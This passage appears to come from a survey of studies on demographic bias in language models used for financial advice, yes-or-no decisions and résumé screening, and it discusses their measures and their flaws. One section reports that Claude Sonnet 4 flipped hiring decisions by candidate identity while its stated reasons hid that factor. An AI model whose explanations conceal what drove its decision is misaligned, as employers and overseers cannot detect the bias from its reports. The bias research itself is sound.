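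Human advisers also treat women and men differently. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of the minutes of about 27,000 real meetings, in which advisers recommended more expensive products to women.

### Financial advice for Indian users

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o advise imaginary Indians who differed in sex, caste, education, employment, age and place of residence. In each of the 31,734 answers, the model also estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. The "before" estimates measure what the model assumes about someone who hasn't given any figures, rather than what it advises.

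In the basic set, which left out caste and district, the model assumed that men started with average total resources of 264,700 rupees and women with 165,400, so men had 60% more. The medians were only 8% apart, at 27,000 and 25,000 rupees. Starting resources did not differ significantly at ages 18, 25 and 30, but at 70 men had 54% more, so the large average gap must come mostly from older people.

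This undermines one of Mahajan's main conclusions. When the prompt named an Indian district, the gap in starting resources fell to 2.5%, and Mahajan infers that the model relies less on sex when the prompt gives a location. But everyone in the district set was 25, and 25-year-olds had no significant gap even without a district, so the change in age is enough to explain the drop.

The income estimates are better evidence of unequal advice. The model's estimates of starting income were nearly the same for men and women of 25, but its estimates of income after following the advice were 12% higher for the men. Some of the wording is consistent with this gap. In one pair, the model advised the man to find a job in a sector such as retail or hospitality, and the woman to train in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts.

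It is less clear how typical such pairs are. A grader model found bias in about 96% of the pairs in the basic set, and people who reviewed a sample of its judgements mostly agreed. Yet 53% of answers to men and 49% of answers to women mentioned risky assets, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the answers were labelled by gender, the grader may have treated harmless differences as stereotypes, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT before the researchers hid the labels.

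Caste also made a large difference. After the advice, members of Scheduled Castes, a group that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged, had an estimated 114,000 rupees less than people in the "General" category, who belong to no such group. The model also mentioned government schemes in 71% of its answers to Scheduled Caste users and 34% of those to General users. This difference may be useful to Scheduled Caste users, because India has some schemes specifically for disadvantaged castes and identical advice could leave them without money they are entitled to.

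### When different advice is right

The same defence can be made for some of the advice to women. Women may, on average, value flexible work more than men do, and a user can't negotiate for parental leave if she doesn't know it is negotiable. For someone planning to have a child, that suggestion could be worth more than a slightly higher salary. People use a personal adviser because they don't want a generic list. On this view, the models are personalising their advice with the little information they have.

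Women's preferences can't justify the lower salary targets, since nobody prefers less pay for the same job, but the labour market might. If employers pay women less, a realistic target for a woman is lower, and a candidate who asks for too much may lose the offer. Disagreement between the models weakens this defence. For the same candidates, Claude's gap was ten times as large as Llama's, so they can't both be accurate. A user who asks what salary to request also wants advice rather than a forecast. An adviser who knows about a pay gap could tell her about it and still recommend the same target as for a man.

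Born and colleagues argue that even an accurate group average would not settle whether the advice is fair. Their prompts contained nothing about children, family plans or preferences. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for applying a group's average to a person who has revealed nothing about herself, whether or not the average is correct. Preferences also depend on circumstances, and Born and colleagues cite research in which men and women differed less in their preference for family-friendly terms once they understood the long-term cost in pay. A model that ranks remote work near the top for women without mentioning that cost could help create the preference it seems to predict.

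For investing, Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether the model is making a legitimate inference about risk tolerance or repeating a bias from its training data. One reason to doubt the first explanation is that women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer. By the usual rules of financial planning, that is a reason to hold more equities rather than fewer.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model should sometimes give different answers for different groups. For example, an American shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. They call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward identical treatment.

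They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are about facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation, and four depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a particular costume. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. For the first half, let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model picks the right group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number on which it sees no difference. For the second half, let $D$ and $E$ be the numbers of questions on which it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

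$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on DiffAware, although it would do very well on most older benchmarks. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 on DiffAware but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on CtxtAware.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b both scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Among the ten models from 2024 that Wang and colleagues tested, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score. With that instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences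 raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes, more hopefully, that models can recognise the relevant differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to identify a difference and judge its importance at the same time. Splitting the task into those two steps improved ten models' results on four benchmarks.

People who favour identical treatment can reasonably object that Wang and colleagues' approach requires someone to decide which differences are legitimate. Half of the question sets depend on disputed values, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into certain occupations. Outsiders can check for identical treatment without settling those disputes. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of their values, and suggest that these users choose only the question sets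 they find relevant. The questions are also multiple-choice, and four of the eight sets are specifically about the United States, so a good score doesn't guarantee good advice.

The distinction between facts and values is still useful for salary advice. "What do women in this job earn?" is a factual question, and the true answer may differ from the one for men. "What should I ask for?" requires a recommendation, and the case for difference awareness doesn't support a lower target for an equally qualified woman. Suggestions about parental leave are harder to judge, because they help many women and the main fault may be that men receive them less often. A model could avoid much of the problem by asking users what they want before it ranks anything, provided it asks both men and women about children.

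## Seventy yes-or-no decisions about people

When a model judges a loan application, the applicant can't ignore the result the way a user can ignore salary advice, and may not know that a model was involved. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 decisions of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The researchers worked at Anthropic, which did not allow customers to automate the high-risk decisions among them. Others have since used their published scenarios to test newer models.

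### From 96 topics to 9,450 prompts

An audit of a real lending or visa system covers only one use and can happen only after the system is built. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to cover many possible uses in advance, so they used a language model to generate them. Given a few examples, such as whether to grant bail or waive a fee, the model produced 96 topics. For each topic, it then wrote a paragraph about a person, leaving blanks for age, race and gender and ending with a yes-or-no question. The researchers instructed it to write cases that leaned towards "yes" but included some reasons to refuse, and in which "yes" was the better outcome for the person.

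The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They dropped those about children, because some versions would have described a child as 90 years old, and those where "yes" did not clearly benefit anyone, such as whether to issue a weather warning. The remaining decisions include organ transplants, mortgages, parole, refunds and whether to go on a date. In one, a junior accountant has glowing references but would need a lot of training, and the question is whether the firm should offer the job.

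The prompts described 135 people, one for each combination of nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders (male, female and non-binary) and five races (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American). Each person appeared in all 70 templates, which made 9,450 prompts. A second version replaced the stated race and gender with a name and pronouns but still gave the age as a number.

The researchers wrote the start of Claude 2's reply, ending with the words "my answer would be", and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

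### The discrimination score

The calculation has three steps. The first removes the small probability of any other word:

$$p = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

The second converts the result to log odds, $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below.

The third fits a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates what holds across all scenarios from what is peculiar to each one:

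$$y = X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ records the person's age, race and gender, and $Z$ records the scenario. The coefficients $\beta$ are the average effects of each trait, $u$ measures how far individual scenarios depart from those averages, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Tamkin and colleagues call the effects discrimination scores. The reference person is a 60-year-old White man (60 is the average of the nine ages), so a positive score for women means that the model favours them over men. Because the dataset contains every combination of traits, subtracting one group's average log odds from another's gives almost the same scores.

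A score of +0.3 multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$. What that does to the probability depends on where it starts:

| Chance of "yes" for the reference person | Chance with a score of +0.3 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 |
| 80% | 84.4% | 4.4 |
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 |

Tamkin and colleagues chose log odds because a probability of 95% has little room to rise, so a plain difference in probabilities would hide a preference in easy cases. But equal scores can have unequal consequences. Among 1,000 applicants, a score of +0.3 means about 74 more approvals if the starting approval rate was 50%, but only about 12 more if it was 95%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% gives a score of −2.3, although only nine fewer applicants in a thousand are approved. An average over many scenarios can therefore depend heavily on cases where the decision was hardly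 in doubt. Anyone comparing two scenarios needs the starting probabilities as well as the scores.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models compressed to save memory, uses probabilities instead. For each scenario, it takes the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average chance of "yes", then averages these gaps across scenarios. The result is easier to interpret, but it can't be negative, so it doesn't show which group a model favours. Accidental differences in wording between the groups' prompts can also increase it.

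### Whom Claude 2 favoured

When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and all four other racial groups over White people. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. These patterns held in most scenarios. Scores were almost always positive for Black people and almost always negative or close to zero for older people.

Names produced smaller racial differences than labels did, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. This may be partly because some names didn't clearly indicate race. Human raters matched the White and Asian names to the intended race every time, but the Black names only 58% of the time. They recognised only 39% of the non-binary names, which included "Ocean".

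To check that the results did not depend on one writing style, the researchers had a model rewrite the scenarios in six ways. These included a bulleted list, an anxious first-person account, a version full of typos and one with coded phrases such as "clean-cut, all-American type". The direction of the differences stayed the same, but emotional wording made them larger and the formal list made them smaller.

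The regression adds up separate effects for race and gender, so it can't detect a disadvantage that affects only Black women, such as the one Salinas and colleagues found in GPT-4's purchase offers. It also doesn't show why Claude 2's bias ran opposite to that of the human employers in the correspondence studies. Tamkin and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or that training against racism and sexism went too far.

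### Errors in the scenarios

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) describe a serious flaw in the dataset. Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to fill the gaps in the templates and allowed it to fix grammar and flow, but it also made other changes. In a scenario about joining the army, it called a 60-year-old White woman "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman "young". Of the 1,890 sets of five prompts that should differ only in race, only 8.5% do, so most of the comparisons are not strict counterfactual tests.

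Human raters had given the prompts an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality. But they saw only 29 of the 70 templates, and a person who reads one version of a prompt can't tell that another is worded differently. The check also missed a scenario that asks whether to suspend someone's account permanently, where "yes" is plainly the worse outcome.

The age results are the least convincing because some combinations of age and role are absurd, such as a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher. Others are legally impossible, such as a 100-year-old recruit, so a model that turns down the recruit is following the law.

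The racial result looks more reliable. Christian and Mazor dropped five faulty scenarios, dropped age as a variable, and rebuilt the remaining 65 with fixed text in which only the race, gender and matching grammar change. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, still favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. These results make it less likely that the wording errors alone produced the original pattern, although Claude 2 itself was not retested.

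### The same scenarios on other models

OpenAI has used the scenarios and the regression in its system cards. OpenAI (2024) reports that its reasoning model o1 was less biased than GPT-4o when the prompt only implied a person's identity, but more biased when the prompt stated it. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3-mini was the least biased of four models when identity was stated and about average when it was implied. Because the ranking depends on how the prompt conveys identity, a company whose files contain names but no racial labels should give more weight to the results for implied identity.

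Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the original scenarios on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log odds by an average of 1.00 and describing them as non-binary raised them by 0.70, while an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. These results resemble Claude 2's. But a model may react to any change in a prompt, so they also paraphrased the reference person's scenarios, aiming to change as many words as switching the identity did. None of the 14 identities moved either model's answers significantly more than the paraphrases did.

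That is a strong reason not to treat one changed verdict as discrimination, but a weaker reason to dismiss an average of 1.00, because the tests compared only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose a label raises the log odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The changes are equally large, but only the label raises the average log odds. In a separate experiment on guessing occupations from biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias using a test that accounts for direction.

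### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompts. Two of the most effective were these:

- A warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, that this rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them, and that discrimination would have legal consequences.
- A statement that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, with a request to decide as if someone had removed them.

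With either instruction, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. An instruction could also lower the score by making the model give everyone the same answer, so the researchers compared the decisions before and after adding the instruction. The correlation was about 0.92, which suggests that the model still distinguished between strong and weak cases.

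But a high correlation doesn't rule out a general shift. If an instruction raised every answer by 2 log odds, the correlation would be 1, even though many more people would get a "yes". The original decisions are also an odd standard, since they are suspected of bias.

Christian and Mazor used a better standard, the model's answer to the same scenario with race and gender removed. The table shows the average distance from that blind answer, in log odds.

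| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions to ignore race and gender partly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those the models would have given without that information. For example, Qwen became more likely to say "yes" to people in general. Some of these shifts probably matter little in practice, since a drop of 3.85 in log-odds from a 99.9% chance of "yes" still leaves about 96%.

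When each model consulted a copy of itself that saw only the redacted scenario, it mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. But the models often didn't consult a copy on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted one only 24% of the time. An employer could instead delete these details before the model sees them, but neither method helps if the rest of the text reveals the person's group.

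### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer might write. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, under names that suggested a race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate, yes or no. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which closely copied the legal warning from the Claude 2 study.

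The simple prompts contained little else. The realistic ones named Meta as the employer, gave the job's location and quoted the description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for White candidates, averaged over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
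| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0 | 2 |

Women were also favoured over men, usually by a smaller margin. With the legal warning that had worked well on Claude 2, Claude Sonnet 4 still had a racial gap of 7 points.

Part of the increase comes from the models being stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt, which left little room for a gap, and 40% with Meta's details. Its gap grew sixfold in percentage points but threefold in log odds, from about 0.17 to 0.49. Greater strictness can't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma-3 12B, which had almost no gap on the simple prompt even in log odds.

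The gaps in the three commercial models were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages on Meta's page that praise diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. The gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points in three commercial models. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised it again, to between 5 and 8 points.

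Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. Its written reasons never mentioned race or sex. On one résumé, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. It listed a military background and poor formatting as concerns for both, but treated them as decisive only for Baker. Any single reversal could be chance, but an employer who checked the explanations for signs of bias would have found none.

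### A correction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex from the model's own calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Some concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along it makes the text look more "male" or more "female" to later layers. The correction works as follows:

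1. Run the model on scenarios from the Claude 2 study and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and rescale the result to get a direction $u$ of length 1.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction $u$. If one group averages 4 and the other 10, the midpoint is 7. An activation at 9 moves to 7, and its position in every perpendicular direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks do this for race and sex together, at every token and in every layer.

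In the four open models, the correction reduced the average racial gap with Meta's details to less than one point. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network. Without the correction, two models favoured alumni network members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory by about 8 points. With it, the gap reversed and was at most about 2 points. This supports the view that the models were responding to race, since the direction used in the correction came from entirely different texts.

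Nguyen and Tan (2025) had tried a related method with less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Karvonen and Marks report that it removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. The newer correction lowered scores on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't apply it without the provider's help.

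Closing the gap can also change how many people get interviews. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the correction, and 67% of both after it. Mistral's rates went from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both, so Black candidates lost interviews and White candidates gained none. The method sets the activations to a midpoint but doesn't control the resulting acceptance rate.

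## Résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates on IT résumés, while the employers in the correspondence studies favoured White ones. Gao and colleagues compared models with those employers more directly by giving 14 models nearly the same task as in the field experiments.

They took 6,006 US adverts for entry-level jobs, matched to the large firms that Kline and colleagues had applied to, and created four pairs of candidates for each advert. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of White Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. The prompt included the firm, job title, location and date, but no list of requirements, so it contained much less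 information about the job than a recruiter would have.

### Testing the difference between paired answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the White name, and in 443 only to the Black name. The gap is therefore

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = \frac{510}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

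Pairs with two identical answers contain no evidence of a preference, so McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the split pairs. If the names made no difference, each split would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ splits in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

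Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. A fair coin tossed 1,396 times should give 698 heads, give or take 37, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured the White name 953 times.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the gap is about 0.15 points, but would be about 0.26 if the White and Black candidates had unrelated profiles. The coin-toss calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but the four pairs for one advert tend to resemble each other. When Gao and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval was 1.8 to 2.4 points, so the conclusion does not change.

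Here are the results for eight of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Release | Callback rate in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
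| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap, though two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured men, and of the other twelve models tested, ten favoured women.

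Because GPT-3.5 was so lenient, percentage points understate its preference. Its racial gap was about 0.26 in log odds. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap of any model in percentage points, but its gap in log odds was about 0.12, in the opposite direction.

A model can also have a gap near zero and still treat the two candidates in a pair differently. In 2,803 pairs, GPT-oss-120b called back only one of two otherwise identical candidates, 1,382 times in one direction and 1,421 in the other. Because it called back so few people, these cases made up about 45% of its callbacks. Gao and colleagues didn't submit the same candidate twice, so it is impossible to tell how many of these differences came from the names and how many from randomness.

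The same model called back 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test, although the prompts and profiles were similar. Gao and colleagues don't explain this. Something in the set-up may have changed between the two runs. That needn't bias the comparison within a pair, but it is a reason to give little weight to this model's results.

### Did newer models reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues describe the change from GPT-3.5 to the later models as a reversal. They suggest that it came from post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves as an assistant. On this account, GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White names from its training text, post-training then pushed later models too far the other way, and the newest models are moving towards neutrality.

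This hypothesis is reasonable, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation. Other 2023 models behaved differently. Claude 2 favoured Black people and women in the 70 decision scenarios. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024 on teaching applications, and found that GPT-3.5 itself rated women and members of racial minorities higher. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. They also gave it very different tasks. One study asked for a yes or no on a short profile and the other for a rating of a full application, so the task could explain the change of direction as well as the model's age could.

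Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, which would fit a single cause such as post-training, but this correlation depends entirely on GPT-3.5. Across the 13 models with results for both race and sex, it is about 0.31, and without GPT-3.5 it is about −0.07. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap but a small sex gap, while Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest sex gap and no significant racial gap.

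In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues likewise suggest post-training as the cause but say that the cause is unclear. A better test would be to run the same résumés through an open model before and after post-training. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers, but not for hiring. Gao and colleagues compare models within the same family, but this can't replace the before-and-after test because the models also differ in size, training data and release date.

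### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gao and colleagues used invented candidates, while Gaebler and colleagues started with 801 people who had applied to a Texas school district. Gaebler and colleagues gave their models each person's résumé and a transcript of their recorded interview answers. Each model summarised the candidate's qualifications, then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

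The researchers made eight versions of every application by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, since a women's college or a historically Black one would have revealed the applicant's gender or race. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though the gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral.

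To test whether the model preferred teachers who resembled the district's racially diverse pupils, the researchers ran GPT-3.5 again with a mostly White district in West Virginia. The result was much the same. Rewording the prompt, leaving out the interviews and telling the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination didn't remove the pattern either.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found no such pattern in four newer open models. They used Indian résumés for 14 jobs and compared surnames from groups that the Indian constitution protects (Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes) with other surnames. Scores did not differ significantly overall, but individual scores could be far apart. For example, GPT-oss-120b gave a complete IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers deleted two required qualifications,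 it gave the résumé 55 under Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy.

These examples are not evidence of caste bias, because Roy and colleagues looked for them after the fact and also found some in the opposite direction. They are still a problem, because an employer with a cut-off of 70 would reject one of these two applicants and interview the other.

### The wording of the job advert

Most hiring audits vary the candidate but not the job advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied both. Six small open-weight models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. In the test for sex bias, half of the 40 adverts used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

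| Advert wording | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6.72 | 6.85 | −0.13 |
| Cooperative | 7.53 | 7.11 | +0.42 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women under assertive wording, because women's scores changed significantly between the two kinds of advert and men's did not. The last column suggests a different description, since men and women scored almost the same under assertive wording and women did better under cooperative wording. Finding a significant change for women but not for men also doesn't establish that the two changes differ, which would require testing the difference between them directly.

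The assertive and cooperative adverts were also for different jobs. The assertive ones included sales strategist, and the cooperative ones included patient care coordinator. When the models saw only the description without the job title, the change was still 0.69 for women and 0.28 for men. The title alone had no significant effect. The wording therefore seems to matter more than the title, although a description can reveal much about the job.

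The race test used two adverts for each of 20 job titles. The "inclusive" version mentioned equal opportunity and welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other version asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style", which research on elite employers links to the exclusion of minority candidates.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
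|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

The cultural-fit wording lowered the scores of Black candidates most. On average, it removed their initial 1.29-point lead over White candidates but did not put them behind. Mistral was an exception, scoring the other groups 1.27 points lower than White candidates under the cultural-fit adverts.

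These effects are probably much larger than an employer would see. The prompts described the candidate only as a job seeker of a stated sex or race, so the models had no other information about the candidate to use. An advert that welcomes underrepresented candidates also gives a model an explicit reason to recommend it to them. The results of an audit that uses a single advert may not apply to other adverts, just as the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured grew when they added details about the employer.

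### One résumé, three questions

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models for a salary estimate, a list of ten suitable jobs and a short written recommendation for each candidate. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter who works under time pressure and has had no training about bias, and as a senior expert who has had some such training.

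All five models gave men a higher average salary estimate than women in both roles. Across these ten results, the gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average estimate for women. The senior role did not reliably reduce the gap. The researchers compared the two roles under three different instructions for each model, and the senior role significantly narrowed the gap in seven of the 15 comparisons and widened it in two.

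The twelve versions had the same work history, education and skills, but the male and female ones differed in a few descriptive phrases as well as in name, title and pronouns. A woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and a man as "technical" and a "technical lead". Some of the phrases for men, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", sound like qualifications, so a model that favors résumés with those phrases is not necessarily biased.

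Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés, with four of the models. They combined the male name, title and pronouns with the female phrases, and vice versa, to measure each effect separately. The table gives the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of women's average salary.

| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male phrases | Total |
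|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

(An asterisk again marks a result that is not statistically significant.) With identical phrases, three of the four models still estimated higher salaries for men, by roughly $900 to $1,200. In the senior role, only Llama did. These figures measure unequal treatment better than the headline gaps, which mix the effect of sex with the effect of how the candidate was described.

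Keita and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of jobs as the number of titles in both divided by the number in either, so two lists of five with three titles in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The average for the top five jobs was low, between 0.13 and 0.37 depending on the model and role. But lists also vary when the prompt stays the same. In a small check with GPT-4o mini and eight résumés, two answers to an identical prompt overlapped by 0.517, and answers for a man and a woman by 0.527, which shows no sign of an effect of sex, at least in this model. The top job was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but this difference could easily come from the "senior manager" phrases.

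In the written recommendations, all five models used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, as ChatGPT did in its reference letters. Much of this difference came from the models repeating their input. About two thirds of the assertive adjectives were "strong", a word the researchers had put only into the male versions.

Keita and colleagues deleted the same résumé words from the men's and women's recommendations. Deleting only the words in each candidate's own résumé would have created a new difference, because "strong" would have disappeared from the men's recommendations but not the women's. In the ordinary recruiter role, the difference in warm adjectives then fell from 2.28 percentage points to 0.06 for GPT-4o mini, and from 1.03 to zero for Mistral. For DeepSeek, 70% of the difference remained, so repetition of résumé words doesn't fully explain it.

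When the male and female versions contained the same phrases, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect in only one of 16 tests, and that effect went against the stereotype. A model that turns a gendered résumé into a gendered recommendation still passes the stereotype on to the next reader, but the remedy is different if the gendered wording came from the applicant.

### How callbacks can favour women and pay estimates men

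Gao and colleagues found that most models call back women more often than men, and Keita and colleagues found that models estimate higher salaries for men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found both patterns in a single study. They gave seven models 120 real résumés under different names and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what pay to offer. Their results suggest that the contrast between the two earlier studies is not only due to the mostly different models and résumés those studies used.

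Taking the models together, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and nearly all the models rated them as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The overall difference was under 3 cents on the dollar, though in one test Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. (These were models from 2023 and early 2024, and their preference for women in hiring is another reason to doubt that all models of GPT-3.5's generation favoured men.)

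Gerszberg and colleagues asked the hiring and pay questions in separate conversations, so a model's decision to hire more women couldn't have caused it to offer them less. The two answers must come from different associations with the same name. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about hiring decisions, and even to overcorrect, because these closely resemble the textbook case of discrimination. To answer a question about pay, a model needs a number, and the natural source is text about what people earn, in which women earn less. Full-time working women in the United States earned 84 cents for each dollar men earned in 2024, according to figures Gerszberg and colleagues cite.

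Nobody has tested this explanation, but one result fits it. Keita and colleagues found that telling the models to base the salary on the name alone made the gap larger in eight of their ten sets of results. They warn, however, that the instruction may simply cause the model to use the name.

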